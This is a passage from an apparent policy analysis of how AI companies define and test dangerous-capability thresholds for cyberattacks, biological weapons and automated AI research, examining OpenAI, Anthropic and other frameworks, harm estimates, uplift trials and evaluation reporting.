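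A grader can test an existing threshold by having an auditor read its definition before seeing any results. The auditor then writes down which records to request and what finding would show whether the threshold has been crossed. For a benchmark cut-off, the records might be the benchmark version, the instructions given to the model, the number of attempts and the complete logs. If the auditor can't write this list from the definition, the company will in effect choose the evidence used to judge it.

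Sometimes the exercise shows that the evidence doesn't exist yet. Anterola and colleagues found enough data to attempt a numerical threshold for cyberattacks, based on a model of expected harm. They didn't find enough for biological weapons, so they described what was missing. That description is still useful to a grader, because a company that names the evidence it lacks tells outsiders more than one that writes only "significant uplift".

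What this test can't detect is evidence that is easy to collect and beside the point.

### OpenAI's "High" threshold for cyberattacks

OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The definition names two ways of doing this: automating whole attacks, from start to finish, on "reasonably hardened targets", and automating the work of finding and exploiting "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". The wording may soon change, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the document.

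A hardened target is one that its owner has secured against attack. A "reasonably" hardened one could be a small firm that installs its software updates, or a bank with staff watching the network all night. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists "reasonably" among the qualifiers that invite subjective interpretation. "Operationally relevant" could likewise cover any flaw in a widely used program, or only flaws that an attacker could exploit in a real campaign.

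Jackson and colleagues observe that thresholds often leave it unclear whether the model is supposed to succeed in the hands of a novice or an expert, and OpenAI's High definition mentions neither. The table compares OpenAI's definition with more specific wording from other definitions that the two 2026 papers quote.

| Detail | OpenAI's High threshold | More specific wording elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
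| Attacker's skill | Not stated | Magic: a talented computer science undergraduate |
| Attacker's resources | Not stated | Magic: three months and $1 million of compute |
| Target | "Reasonably hardened" | Meta: fully patched and protected by multi-factor authentication |
| Tools | Not stated | OpenAI's Critical threshold: a "tool-augmented model" |
| Human help | Implied by "automating" | OpenAI's Critical threshold: "without human intervention" |
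| Success rate | Not stated | Meta: "reliably", with no figure |
| Baseline | "Existing" bottlenecks, with no date | Google DeepMind: "without generative AI" |

OpenAI's definition of its Critical threshold mentions tools, but its definition of High does not. One evaluator could infer that High applies to a model working without tools, while another could assume that OpenAI meant to allow them in both cases. The word "including" in the High definition also suggests that a model could count as High by removing a bottleneck in some third way, perhaps by writing convincing fraudulent emails in huge numbers.

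The missing success rate may be the most important gap. Anterola and colleagues draw their evidence of model capabilities from a simulated corporate network on which an AI agent attempts a 32-step attack. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each step once it has completed the ones before. It will finish the whole attack in about 19% of attempts (0.95^32). One evaluator could reasonably say that a model which fails four times in five hasn't automated the operation. Another could reply that an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. They would be disagreeing about identical results, so High would fail even the version of the agreement test in which everyone has the same information.

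Jackson and colleagues object more generally to thresholds that classify a model as either dangerous or safe when its behavior is probabilistic. A threshold that states a success rate and a number of attempts would partly meet that objection and still give a yes-or-no result.

OpenAI's High threshold also does poorly on replication, because its definition names no test, target network or pass mark. An outside team would have to invent all three, and an auditor would have to do the same before deciding what to request. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the solver breaks into practice systems to find hidden text, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% about three months later. Nothing in the definition of High connects it to a score, so a reader can't tell whether 76% meets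 the threshold, falls short of it or is irrelevant.

The result on prediction is more mixed. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, so outsiders can at least expect a High verdict to bring stronger safeguards before release. They also had some warning of such verdicts, since Axios reported in December 2025 that the company was planning and evaluating "as though each new model could reach 'high'". This cautious policy made OpenAI's behavior easier to predict but didn't clarify where the threshold lies.

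OpenAI has since had to decide where High ends and Critical begins. It assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High and not Critical. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company's forthcoming model Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that, after more evidence and further evaluations, the company believed Astra did meet it. Updating the assessment as evidence comes in is sensible, but neither the High nor the Critical definition specifies how much evidence is enough. An outsider therefore could not have predicted when the assessment would change, or checked from the definition alone that it changed at the right time.

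High still has some meaning. Evaluators would surely agree that a model is below it if it can't find or exploit any software flaw, and above it if it routinely breaks into well-defended companies by itself. But they would disagree about the models in between, which are the ones a company needs a threshold for.

### Why the baseline has to stay fixed

A threshold based on uplift needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether a model is judged to cross the threshold. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend comparing a model with appropriate "base cases" to tell a minimal increase in risk from a substantial one.

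Suppose a company says a model crosses its threshold if it raises novices' success rate on a standard attack exercise by 20 percentage points. The company then releases three models, one after another, with these invented results.

| Novices working with | Success rate | Gain over no AI | Gain over the previous best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | – | – |
| Model 1 | 15% | 10 points | 10 points |
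| Model 2 | 25% | 20 points | 10 points |
| Model 3 | 35% | 30 points | 10 points |

Models 2 and 3 cross the threshold when compared with people without AI, but no model crosses it when compared with the best model already available, even though novices now succeed seven times as often as they did at the start. Jackson and colleagues warn that comparisons with earlier AI systems can gradually normalize intolerable risks in this way.

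Requiring that a model be the only one that enables an attack is stricter still. Stelling and colleagues note that Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. If two companies finish equally capable models in the same week, the first to be released might meet this condition, but the second would not, because attackers could already use the first. The result would then depend on the order of release rather than on what either model can do.

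Jackson and colleagues claim that most frameworks compare models in roughly this way. That seems too strong for the cyber thresholds they reproduce. Amazon's does make such a comparison, but several others name no baseline, and Meta's threat scenarios refer to the black-market cost of services and the time that human experts would need. Anterola and colleagues also classify both of OpenAI's cyber thresholds as specifying no counterfactual. A missing baseline may be the more common fault, and it causes the same problem, because each evaluator has to supply one. For example, OpenAI uses the phrase "existing bottlenecks", but if GPT-5.6 Sol has already removed a bottleneck, it is unclear whether that bottleneck still "exists" when the company tests the next model.

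A dangerous ability can't be defined by comparing a model with its competitors, because two evaluators who test the same model six months apart could make identical measurements and reach opposite verdicts. The comparison does show what a particular release would change, which a company deciding whether to release might well want to know.

"No AI" is probably the easiest fixed baseline to maintain, because testers can still run a control group without access to AI. They could also measure the control group once, publish its success rate and keep the exercise unchanged. Both methods will become less reliable over time, the first as people forget how to work without AI and the second as the old exercise stops resembling real networks. A company can then announce a new baseline, with its date and the reason for the change, so that outsiders can recalculate earlier verdicts.

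### Measurable and still wrong

A company could fix all of these problems by replacing its description with a benchmark. Suppose the company announces that a model crosses the threshold if it correctly answers at least 140 of 200 cybersecurity questions, with set instructions and one attempt at each question. Evaluators A and B now flag the same seven of their twenty models, and their kappa is 1. Outsiders could run the test, predict the verdict from the score and tell an auditor exactly which records to request.

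Suppose that long trials with skilled attackers later show that eight of the twenty models can carry out the kind of attack the company was worried about. The benchmark flagged five of the eight and missed three, so its false-negative rate, the share of dangerous models it misses, is 3/8, or 37.5%. Two of the seven models it flagged could not carry out the attack.

Like xAI's limit on answers to restricted questions, the cut-off is measurable but has poor validity. None of the earlier tests would have revealed this, because they examine whether people can apply the threshold, not whether it picks out the right models. The benchmark might test knowledge when the danger lies in carrying out a long series of steps. Allowing only one attempt per question might also understate what a patient attacker could get. According to Jackson and colleagues, tests also often underestimate models because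 determined attackers combine a model's output with tools they already have.

If the company lowered the cut-off to 120 correct answers, it might catch seven of the eight dangerous models, which would reduce the false-negative rate to 12.5%. But it might also flag five of the twelve harmless ones instead of two. In 2023, the UK government similarly suggested setting low "buffer" thresholds so that a company would act before a model reached the level of real concern. Kappa, the agreement score, would be 1 at either cut-off, so it doesn't help in choosing between them.

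In practice, nobody has a list of the truly dangerous models, so a company needs a better but more expensive measure to check its benchmark against, such as a trial with human participants. It also needs a clear definition of what the benchmark is supposed to predict. OpenAI's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, calls for evaluations that give "high precision and high recall indications" of whether a model has reached a threshold. Recall is the share of models over the threshold that the test flags, or one minus the false-negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged models that are over the threshold. In the example with 140 correct answers, recall is 62.5% and precision is about 71%. OpenAI can't calculate either figure for High until it decides which models count as having reached High, so the vague definition also makes it harder to check whether its tests are valid.

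The UK government thought that no set of predefined observations was likely to detect every identified risk reliably, and it suggested that companies also consider expert forecasts and worrying behavior found in exploratory testing. This evidence could reduce false negatives, but evaluators will weigh it differently, so they would probably agree less often on whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company can limit this problem by letting the extra evidence trigger safeguards but never cancel them, so that a test score above the cut-off always triggers them.

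## Can vague threshold language be turned into numbers?

A benchmark cut-off can be exact and still miss dangerous models if nobody has worked out how scores relate to harm. Several research groups have tried to establish that relationship. Some start with a limit on harm and calculate what a model would have to do to exceed it, while others measure a model's effects directly.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

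In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue that a developer should first state how much risk is too much. One of their examples limits how many percentage points a model may add to the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They consider risk thresholds like this more principled than capability thresholds, but harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mostly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

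Suppose a company accepts one chance in 10,000 per year that its model contributes to a certain attack, and expects 20 groups a year to attempt it with the model's help (invented figures). Each group can then have at most about a 0.0005% chance of success. The company would set its capability threshold at the test score where the model's help raises a group's chance of success to that limit.

If the number of groups doubled, the permitted chance would halve and the threshold would have to come down, even though the model hadn't changed. Capability thresholds usually don't account for this. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) observes that these thresholds mainly show whether harm is possible and often leave out external factors such as the threat landscape, which makes safeguards harder to justify and calibrate.

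### Borrowing limits from other industries

Someone still has to choose the acceptable level of risk, and other industries have done so. As Ziosi and colleagues report, US aviation rules require failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

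The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposed that AI companies borrow limits of this kind. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) examines Anthropic's first policy, which defined a catastrophe as an event with at least 1,000 deaths. It cites a survey in which the maximum tolerable probability of such an event ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. The levels regulators considered "broadly acceptable" were generally a hundred times lower. IAPS tentatively suggested that a company pick a figure from the maximum range for ASL-4 and use a figure a hundred times lower for ASL-3.

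Anthropic's planned threshold was probably much looser. It had tentatively placed ASL-4 at the point where the risk of misuse from AI in a given field equaled the risk without AI. Anderson-Samways and colleagues put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 per year, so this threshold would have been a hundred times higher than the loosest tolerance in the survey. They also objected to any threshold defined relative to existing risk, because studies disagree about that risk and a company could choose whichever estimate suited it. They preferred a threshold based on an absolute increase in risk, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that would not have been possible without AI.

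The proposal makes the choice of a number more visible but doesn't settle which number to use. The loosest and strictest tolerances differ by a factor of a million, and a company could cite precedent for either. The limit also applies to each model separately, so ten models that each fall just under the loosest limit could together carry a risk of about one catastrophe every thousand years.

Another problem is that nobody can check such small probabilities for AI. Aviation regulators have records of millions of flights and can test components until they fail, but there is no comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an OECD.AI article about the AI Action Summit (not the paper by Koessler and colleagues), warns to "beware the analogy" with aviation and nuclear power. IAPS described its figures as very early recommendations and wanted a government or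 industry body to develop a standard.

### Estimating the harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect a capability to an amount of harm. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI and multiply the result by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, which lets anyone use the model through the developer's servers. It is 2 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its safeguards.

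They applied this method to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that completed the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 runs. They started with about $500 billion a year in harm from cybercrime without AI, divided it among ten types of attack, and estimated how many extra attempts the model would cause. For example, they assumed that large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. If 60% of those 5,000 extra attempts succeeded and each caused $4 million in harm, the added harm would be $12 billion a year.

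| Type of attack | Extra attempts per year | Chance of success | Harm per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Basic malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Business email fraud | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
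| Ransomware against large companies | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large companies | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
| Four types of more advanced attack | Under 200 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | $0.25 billion |
| **Total** | | | | **$67.9 billion** |

Most of these figures are assumptions.

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime without AI | $500 billion a year | Outside estimate based partly on victim surveys |
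| Completion of the simulated attack | 6 of 10 runs | Measured |
| Success against real large companies | 60% | Assumed to match the simulation |
| Division among ten types of attack | See the previous table | Assumed, and adjusted to add up to $500 billion |
| Increase in attempts | 2–20% | Assumed |
| Success rates for the other attacks | 0.1–30% | Assumed |
| Release factors | 0 to 2 | Assumed |

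The subtraction also omits the extra harm existing criminals could do by using the model. The table counts only additional attempts, so attacks that would have happened anyway cancel out. If these criminals' success rates rose to the levels in the table for the first six types of attack, the paper's inputs would imply another $96.5 billion in harm.

Anterola and colleagues compare their results with the $1 billion limit in California's SB 53. They treat the limit only as a rough reference, because the law refers to damage from a single incident and their figure of $67.9 billion is a yearly total. To bring that total below $1 billion, safeguards would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what a public API allows. This is a much clearer target than OpenAI's commitment to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks. An auditor could test it by measuring, for instance, how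 often banned users get through identity checks.

### Is the precision false?

An obvious objection is that "$67.9 billion" is far more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies. The external estimate of cybercrime costs has a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and every result is proportional to that estimate.

| How the developer releases the model | Added harm if cybercrime is $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
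|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public API | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public API with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| API for vetted users | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The figure for a public API varies tenfold but stays above $1 billion. It also stays above that level when several other assumptions change. The paper separately estimates a large company's chance of being successfully attacked by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, which gives 8.4% instead of 60%. Using 8.4% would reduce the total only to about $52 billion. If AI also helped defenders prevent three quarters of the added harm from the four simplest types of attack, the total would be $30.7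 billion.

The conclusion about vetted users is less certain. The central estimate of added harm would exceed $1 billion if the release factors were a little over three times higher, and nobody has measured those factors.

A tenfold error might therefore be tolerable for deciding whether to release this model to everyone, but the calculation is much less useful for setting a capability threshold, which it is supposed to help do. If a model never completed the simulated attack, its added harm would still be $49.9 billion under the same assumptions, because most of the total comes from phishing, fraud and other simple attacks. A limit of $1 billion would rule out public release for that model as well as for Mythos Preview. The limit is also only 0.2% of the assumed level of cybercrime, so a very small increase in crime would exceed it.

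Anterola and colleagues accept that their proposed trigger doesn't depend on the dollar figures. Its lowest level requires stronger safeguards once a model can complete the simulated attack at all. Testers would use a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), a fixed software setup and a number of runs chosen in advance. GPT-5.5, which completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs, and Mythos Preview both met this condition in April 2026.

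The paper requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but this doesn't prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, as intended. Under the paper's chosen method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once. A model with a 5% chance of completing the attack in each run would trigger the threshold about 40% of the time in ten runs and 64% in twenty. It would be simpler to state the rule as "at least one success in ten runs" and accept that luck plays a part.

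People can dispute explicit assumptions, which is the best reply to the charge of false precision. A critic who thinks AI will increase phishing by 5% instead of 20% can change that input and see the total fall by $14.4 billion. Nobody can correct the phrase "reasonably hardened targets" in this way. The calculation also showed that the simulated attack, its main measure of capability, has surprisingly little effect on the total. This defense of using numbers works only when a company publishes its inputs and gives the result as a range. A figure of $67.9 billion on its own would be more misleading than an adjective, because it would look like a measurement.

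### Replacing single figures with probabilities

Jackson and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks to keep the uncertainty visible throughout the calculation. A Bayesian network is a diagram of connected variables. Each variable has a probability for every state it can be in, and those probabilities depend on the variables that influence it. When new evidence changes one part of the network, software updates the rest.

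Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model can write phishing messages as well as an expert. An attack has a 10% chance of success with expert-level messages and a 2% chance without them, so its overall chance is 3.6% (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%). If new tests raise the chance that the model is at expert level to 60%, the attack's chance of success rises to 6.8%. These figures are invented, and a real network would have many more variables.

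Researchers can also change one input at a time to see which has the greatest effect on risk. This could show a company writing a threshold which capability most needs a test. Jackson and colleagues report that people have used Bayesian networks in fields with few recorded accidents, such as shipping and the chemical industry.

When data is scarce, the network relies on experts, and whoever builds it must decide how much weight to give their opinions. One method treats an expert's estimate as equivalent to a certain number of observations. If the estimate counts as 200 observations, 20 real incidents will barely change it, but if it counts as 10, the same incidents will largely override it. A probability distribution can therefore still contain guesswork, although it presents that guesswork more honestly.

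Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such networks oversimplify reality and need regular maintenance, and that they are hard to validate because no data exists on when a cyber risk became intolerable. They propose no threshold, and they think society should decide what is intolerable even when a reliable probability is available.

### Why biological weapons get no number

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but here researchers can't observe any of its three terms. The number of attempted sophisticated attacks in modern times is effectively zero, nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Later incident data could correct a bad estimate for cyberattacks, but experts who refine their estimates for biological weapons have no record of attacks to test them against.

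The paper divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies together the chances of completing each one. AI models already help a great deal with planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score around 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. The hands-on stages remain much harder, although the paper warns that laboratory automation and biological design tools are making them easier. It concludes that large gains in planning may make little difference while the later stages remain hard.

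A model that helped only with planning could double the chance of a successful attack while leaving the absolute risk tiny, because the overall chance is the product of the chances of success at each stage. The paper's draft threshold is based on the relative increase. It would apply if simulations based on expert estimates showed the chance of success rising by more than a preset multiple, such as 2. To exclude models that help only with planning, the paper also requires the increase to come mainly from the difficult later stages. Nobody has yet produced the estimates for those stages, so the paper describes the draft as a target and not a usable threshold.

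Existing trials show how easily a model's result could fall on either side of a limit of 2. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the limit. They add that the samples were small and the results had no confidence intervals. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier result of 2.53 for Opus 4, apparently from a different Anthropic trial, which would put that model over the limit.

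### Measuring uplift with an experiment

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, try to define "material uplift", the phrase in Amazon's threshold, in terms of results from a large experiment rather than estimates of how often attacks would happen. Participants had to have little expertise in the relevant science, but they needed at least one college-level course for every field except nuclear weapons.

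The study had teams plan attacks in fictional scenarios and obtained usable results from 527 of them. One group of teams used ordinary internet search, another used an unreleased AI model, and the third planned without the model and revised its work with the model's help the next day. Scientific and security experts then rated the plans without knowing which had involved AI. Comparing the groups let the researchers test whether the model helped people write a plan from scratch and whether it helped them improve an existing one.

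Uplift counts as material if, for both new and revised plans, the model improves at least one rating by at least 10% of its scale and the difference is statistically significant. For a probability rated from 0 to 100%, this means an improvement of at least ten percentage points. The threshold is arbitrary, but evaluators can apply it far more consistently than the word "material".

A model must also pass a reliability test, based on how often experts thought the AI-assisted plans would succeed. The researchers took their cut-offs from the success rates of past plots.

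| Field | Material uplift | Chance of delivering the weapon (cut-off) | Chance of mass casualties (cut-off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 11% (55%) | 11% (3%) |
| Biological | No | 7% (26%) | 2.6% (4%) |
| Radiological | Yes | 23% (7%) | 21% (2%) |
| Nuclear | No | 8% (17%), for obtaining and smuggling material | Not assessed |

Only the radiological results met both conditions. Amazon then added training data and filters aimed at the problem, and the model was below the thresholds in a repeat of the test. So the method led to a decision, which few other proposals have done.

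The radiological finding is less clear than it appears in the table, though. The rule requires material uplift for both new and revised plans, but the written results report significant radiological uplift only for new ones. Two other numerical criteria also failed to distinguish between the four fields, because the model exceeded the cut-offs for expert-level and technical instruction in all of them.

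The reliability cut-offs are less well supported. The 7% figure for radiological weapons comes from 3 successes in 42 plots, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.5% to 19.5%. No radiological plot in the data caused 100 casualties, so the researchers based the 2% cut-off on a single attack that caused 50. Using past success rates also means, oddly, that a model whose chemical plans had a 50% chance of delivering a weapon would pass that part of the test, while one whose radiological plans had a 10% chance would fail.

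The experts' ratings may not be realistic either. They gave chemical plans the same 11% chance of delivering a weapon and of causing mass casualties, which implies that almost every delivery would cause mass casualties. In the historical data, only 11 of the 214 chemical attacks that used an agent (about 5%) caused mass casualties.

Relying on statistical significance could also let a company stay below the threshold by recruiting fewer people, because a small study is less likely to find a significant difference even when the model provides substantial help. A rule-out requirement would avoid this by making the company show that the uplift was probably below ten points, which would reward larger studies.

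### Measuring a break in the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research that applies when, over at least three months, a company's models improve at least five times faster than their earlier trend. They don't estimate the expected harm from automated AI research because it has no single route to harm.

The figure of 12 extra months of progress comes from Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds. Anthropic's doubled rate produces 24 months of progress in a year, which is 12 extra months. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, its fivefold rate produces 15 months of progress in that time, which is also 12 extra months.

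The paper measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For Mythos Preview, it used Anthropic's own version of the index:

- Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days, or 16.4 points a year. This is the earlier trend.
- Between Claude Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, it rose from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year.

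Progress was therefore about 2.7 times faster than before, well short of the fivefold threshold. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to meet it, so small errors in reading the scores wouldn't change the result. A poorly chosen trend could change it, though, and this one is based on only two models. The trend has to come from a fixed period because, if it included recent models, steady acceleration would keep raising the standard for what counts as fast.

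Outsiders can check most of this calculation, which they can't do for Anthropic's November finding that its own threshold had been met. But the method shows only that progress sped up, not whether AI or something else, such as more computing power, caused it. It also measures only past progress, because a model's score reflects the work that produced it, not the research the model will later speed up. Since the calculation usually relies on release dates, a company could also make its progress look slower by delaying a release.

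The threshold also misses sustained acceleration below the fivefold rate. A company that kept improving three times as fast as its trend would gain two extra years of progress every year, twice what Anthropic's definition requires, without triggering the threshold. Counting the extra progress directly would fix this. A threshold of 12 extra months of progress within any one-year period would cover both companies' definitions. By that measure, Mythos Preview was a gain of about seven months over Opus 4.5.

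## How specific must the tests behind a threshold be?

Even when a threshold is exact, the result of testing a model against it can depend heavily on how the company runs the test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a score of 0.912 for Claude Opus 4.6 on a set of virology tasks, above the company's cut-off of 0.8. The score counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in five attempts. If the attempts were independent, the same model could have scored as low as 0.38 with a single attempt per task. If a framework gave the cut-off but not the number of attempts, the same model could therefore score above or below the cut-off, depending on how many attempts the company allowed.

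### What a framework would have to state

The number of attempts is one detail among many. A framework would have to cover at least the following before outsiders could tell how a company will reach its verdict.

| What to state | How the same model could pass or fail without it |
|---|---|
| Which tests | It might beat experts on written questions and do poorly at guiding a novice through lab work |
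| How hard testers try to elicit ability | It might fail a task alone and succeed with better instructions, more attempts or software tools |
| How often the company tests | It might fall short in January, gain better tools by June and still count as below the threshold |
| What result triggers further study | It might do well on a quick test and never face the slower, more realistic one |
| What result settles the matter | One reader might call it "below the threshold" and another "not ruled out", from identical scores |
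| Who checks | It might pass the company's own tests and fail when outsiders repeat them |

A framework needs separate rules for triggering further study and for deciding whether a risk is present, because cheap tests are rarely conclusive. Gupta and colleagues recommend separating preliminary signals of risk from confirmed findings. A company can then set a low threshold for the cheap test, accept some false alarms, and reserve the expensive trial for models that exceed the threshold.

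Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on several of these points. On elicitation, OpenAI gets 90% for outlining a range of methods in some depth, while five companies get 0%. Anthropic and Microsoft get 75% for recognizing that testers should match what realistic attackers could do, though neither quantifies this.

Anthropic gets 100% on testing frequency for version 2.2 of its policy, the only framework to combine a fixed interval with a measure of growth in computing power. Naver gets 90% for promising to test every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold. Seven of the twelve get 10% or less. Seven also get 10% or less for explaining how they allow for improvements made after training, such as fine-tuning and new tools, which can make an old test result misleading even when no new model is released.

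The top scores for outside checks are even lower. No company scores above 25% for letting third parties vet its test protocols. Anthropic scores highest for having outsiders repeat its tests, at 50%, and OpenAI scores 25%, but both companies can decide whether this happens. All twelve companies score 0% on committing to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

### What companies disclose about their tests

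Outsiders mostly rely on model cards, also called model reports or system cards, to learn what the testers did. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for how these reports describe benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies.

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's results, a baseline such as human performance, and the company's interpretation. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

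For full credit on the criterion about rule-outs, a company must state which scores would indicate that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability, give its reasons, and disclose whether it chose those scores before running the test. In the standard's sample answer, an imaginary company registers a 60% cut-off with a third party before testing. Science and engineering undergraduates score 60% on the test, which is multiple-choice and probably much easier than helping someone in a laboratory. A model that scores below 60% therefore almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting ability. A higher score is only weak evidence that the model has the ability, so the company would have to test further.

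The standard applies only to reporting. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a company could fully meet it while running badly flawed tests, as long as it disclosed enough for readers to spot the flaws.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate STREAM. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were met fully or partly by at least one report. No report met the other seven, which include a full account of elicitation, an example question, and a statement of what evidence would have led to a different conclusion.

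OpenAI released its o3 report on April 16, 2025, a day after the date on the framework that earned 90% for elicitation. So a company can describe its elicitation methods well in a framework without telling readers which ones it used on a particular model.

The o3 report also shows why naming a benchmark isn't enough. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks one correct answer, and o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the test's designer, later ran both models in its recommended format, where they had to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. If a rule required a full assessment whenever a model clearly outperformed its predecessor, OpenAI's results would not have triggered one, but SecureBio's might well have.

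Google DeepMind did not report human scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro had improved on earlier Gemini models but not how it compared with experts. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other sources, the model scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and about the same on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of the six. Three reports from one spring are a small sample, and Reed and colleagues think reporting has generally become more detailed over time.

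### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

In early 2025 Anthropic concluded that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need ASL-3 safeguards, but it expected that a model released soon afterwards might. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company began preparing the safeguards in advance. Anthropic activated them when it released Claude Opus 4 that May, but said it had "not yet determined" whether the model required them. Its policy called for the safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Anthropic said it might remove them if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold.

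Some of the evidence came from a trial in which groups of 8–10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had only basic internet resources, while others could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Staff at Deloitte graded the plans. Of the seven companies in the institute's July 2025 index, the indicator listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

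| | Average score | Compared with the internet-only group (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 points | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 points | 2.53 times |
| ASL-3 cut-off | 70% (calculated from the ratio) | 2.8 times |

Opus 4 passes if only the averages are compared with the cut-off, but its margin of error runs from 50% to 76%, which includes the 70% that would have crossed the line. The small control group adds further uncertainty. Sonnet 4's range goes no higher than 53%. This difference fits with Anthropic's decision to rule out the need for ASL-3 safeguards for Sonnet 4 but not for Opus 4.

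The other evidence on Opus 4 was mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. In the planning trial, every participant who used Opus 4 produced a plan with at least one critical failure. A rule that required proof of danger would probably have allowed the model's release without the extra safeguards.

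Anthropic acknowledged in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that written plans are an imperfect guide to what people can do in a laboratory. In 2024 it ran a laboratory experiment with eight people and saw no benefit from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. It then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum.

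*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked on their own on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

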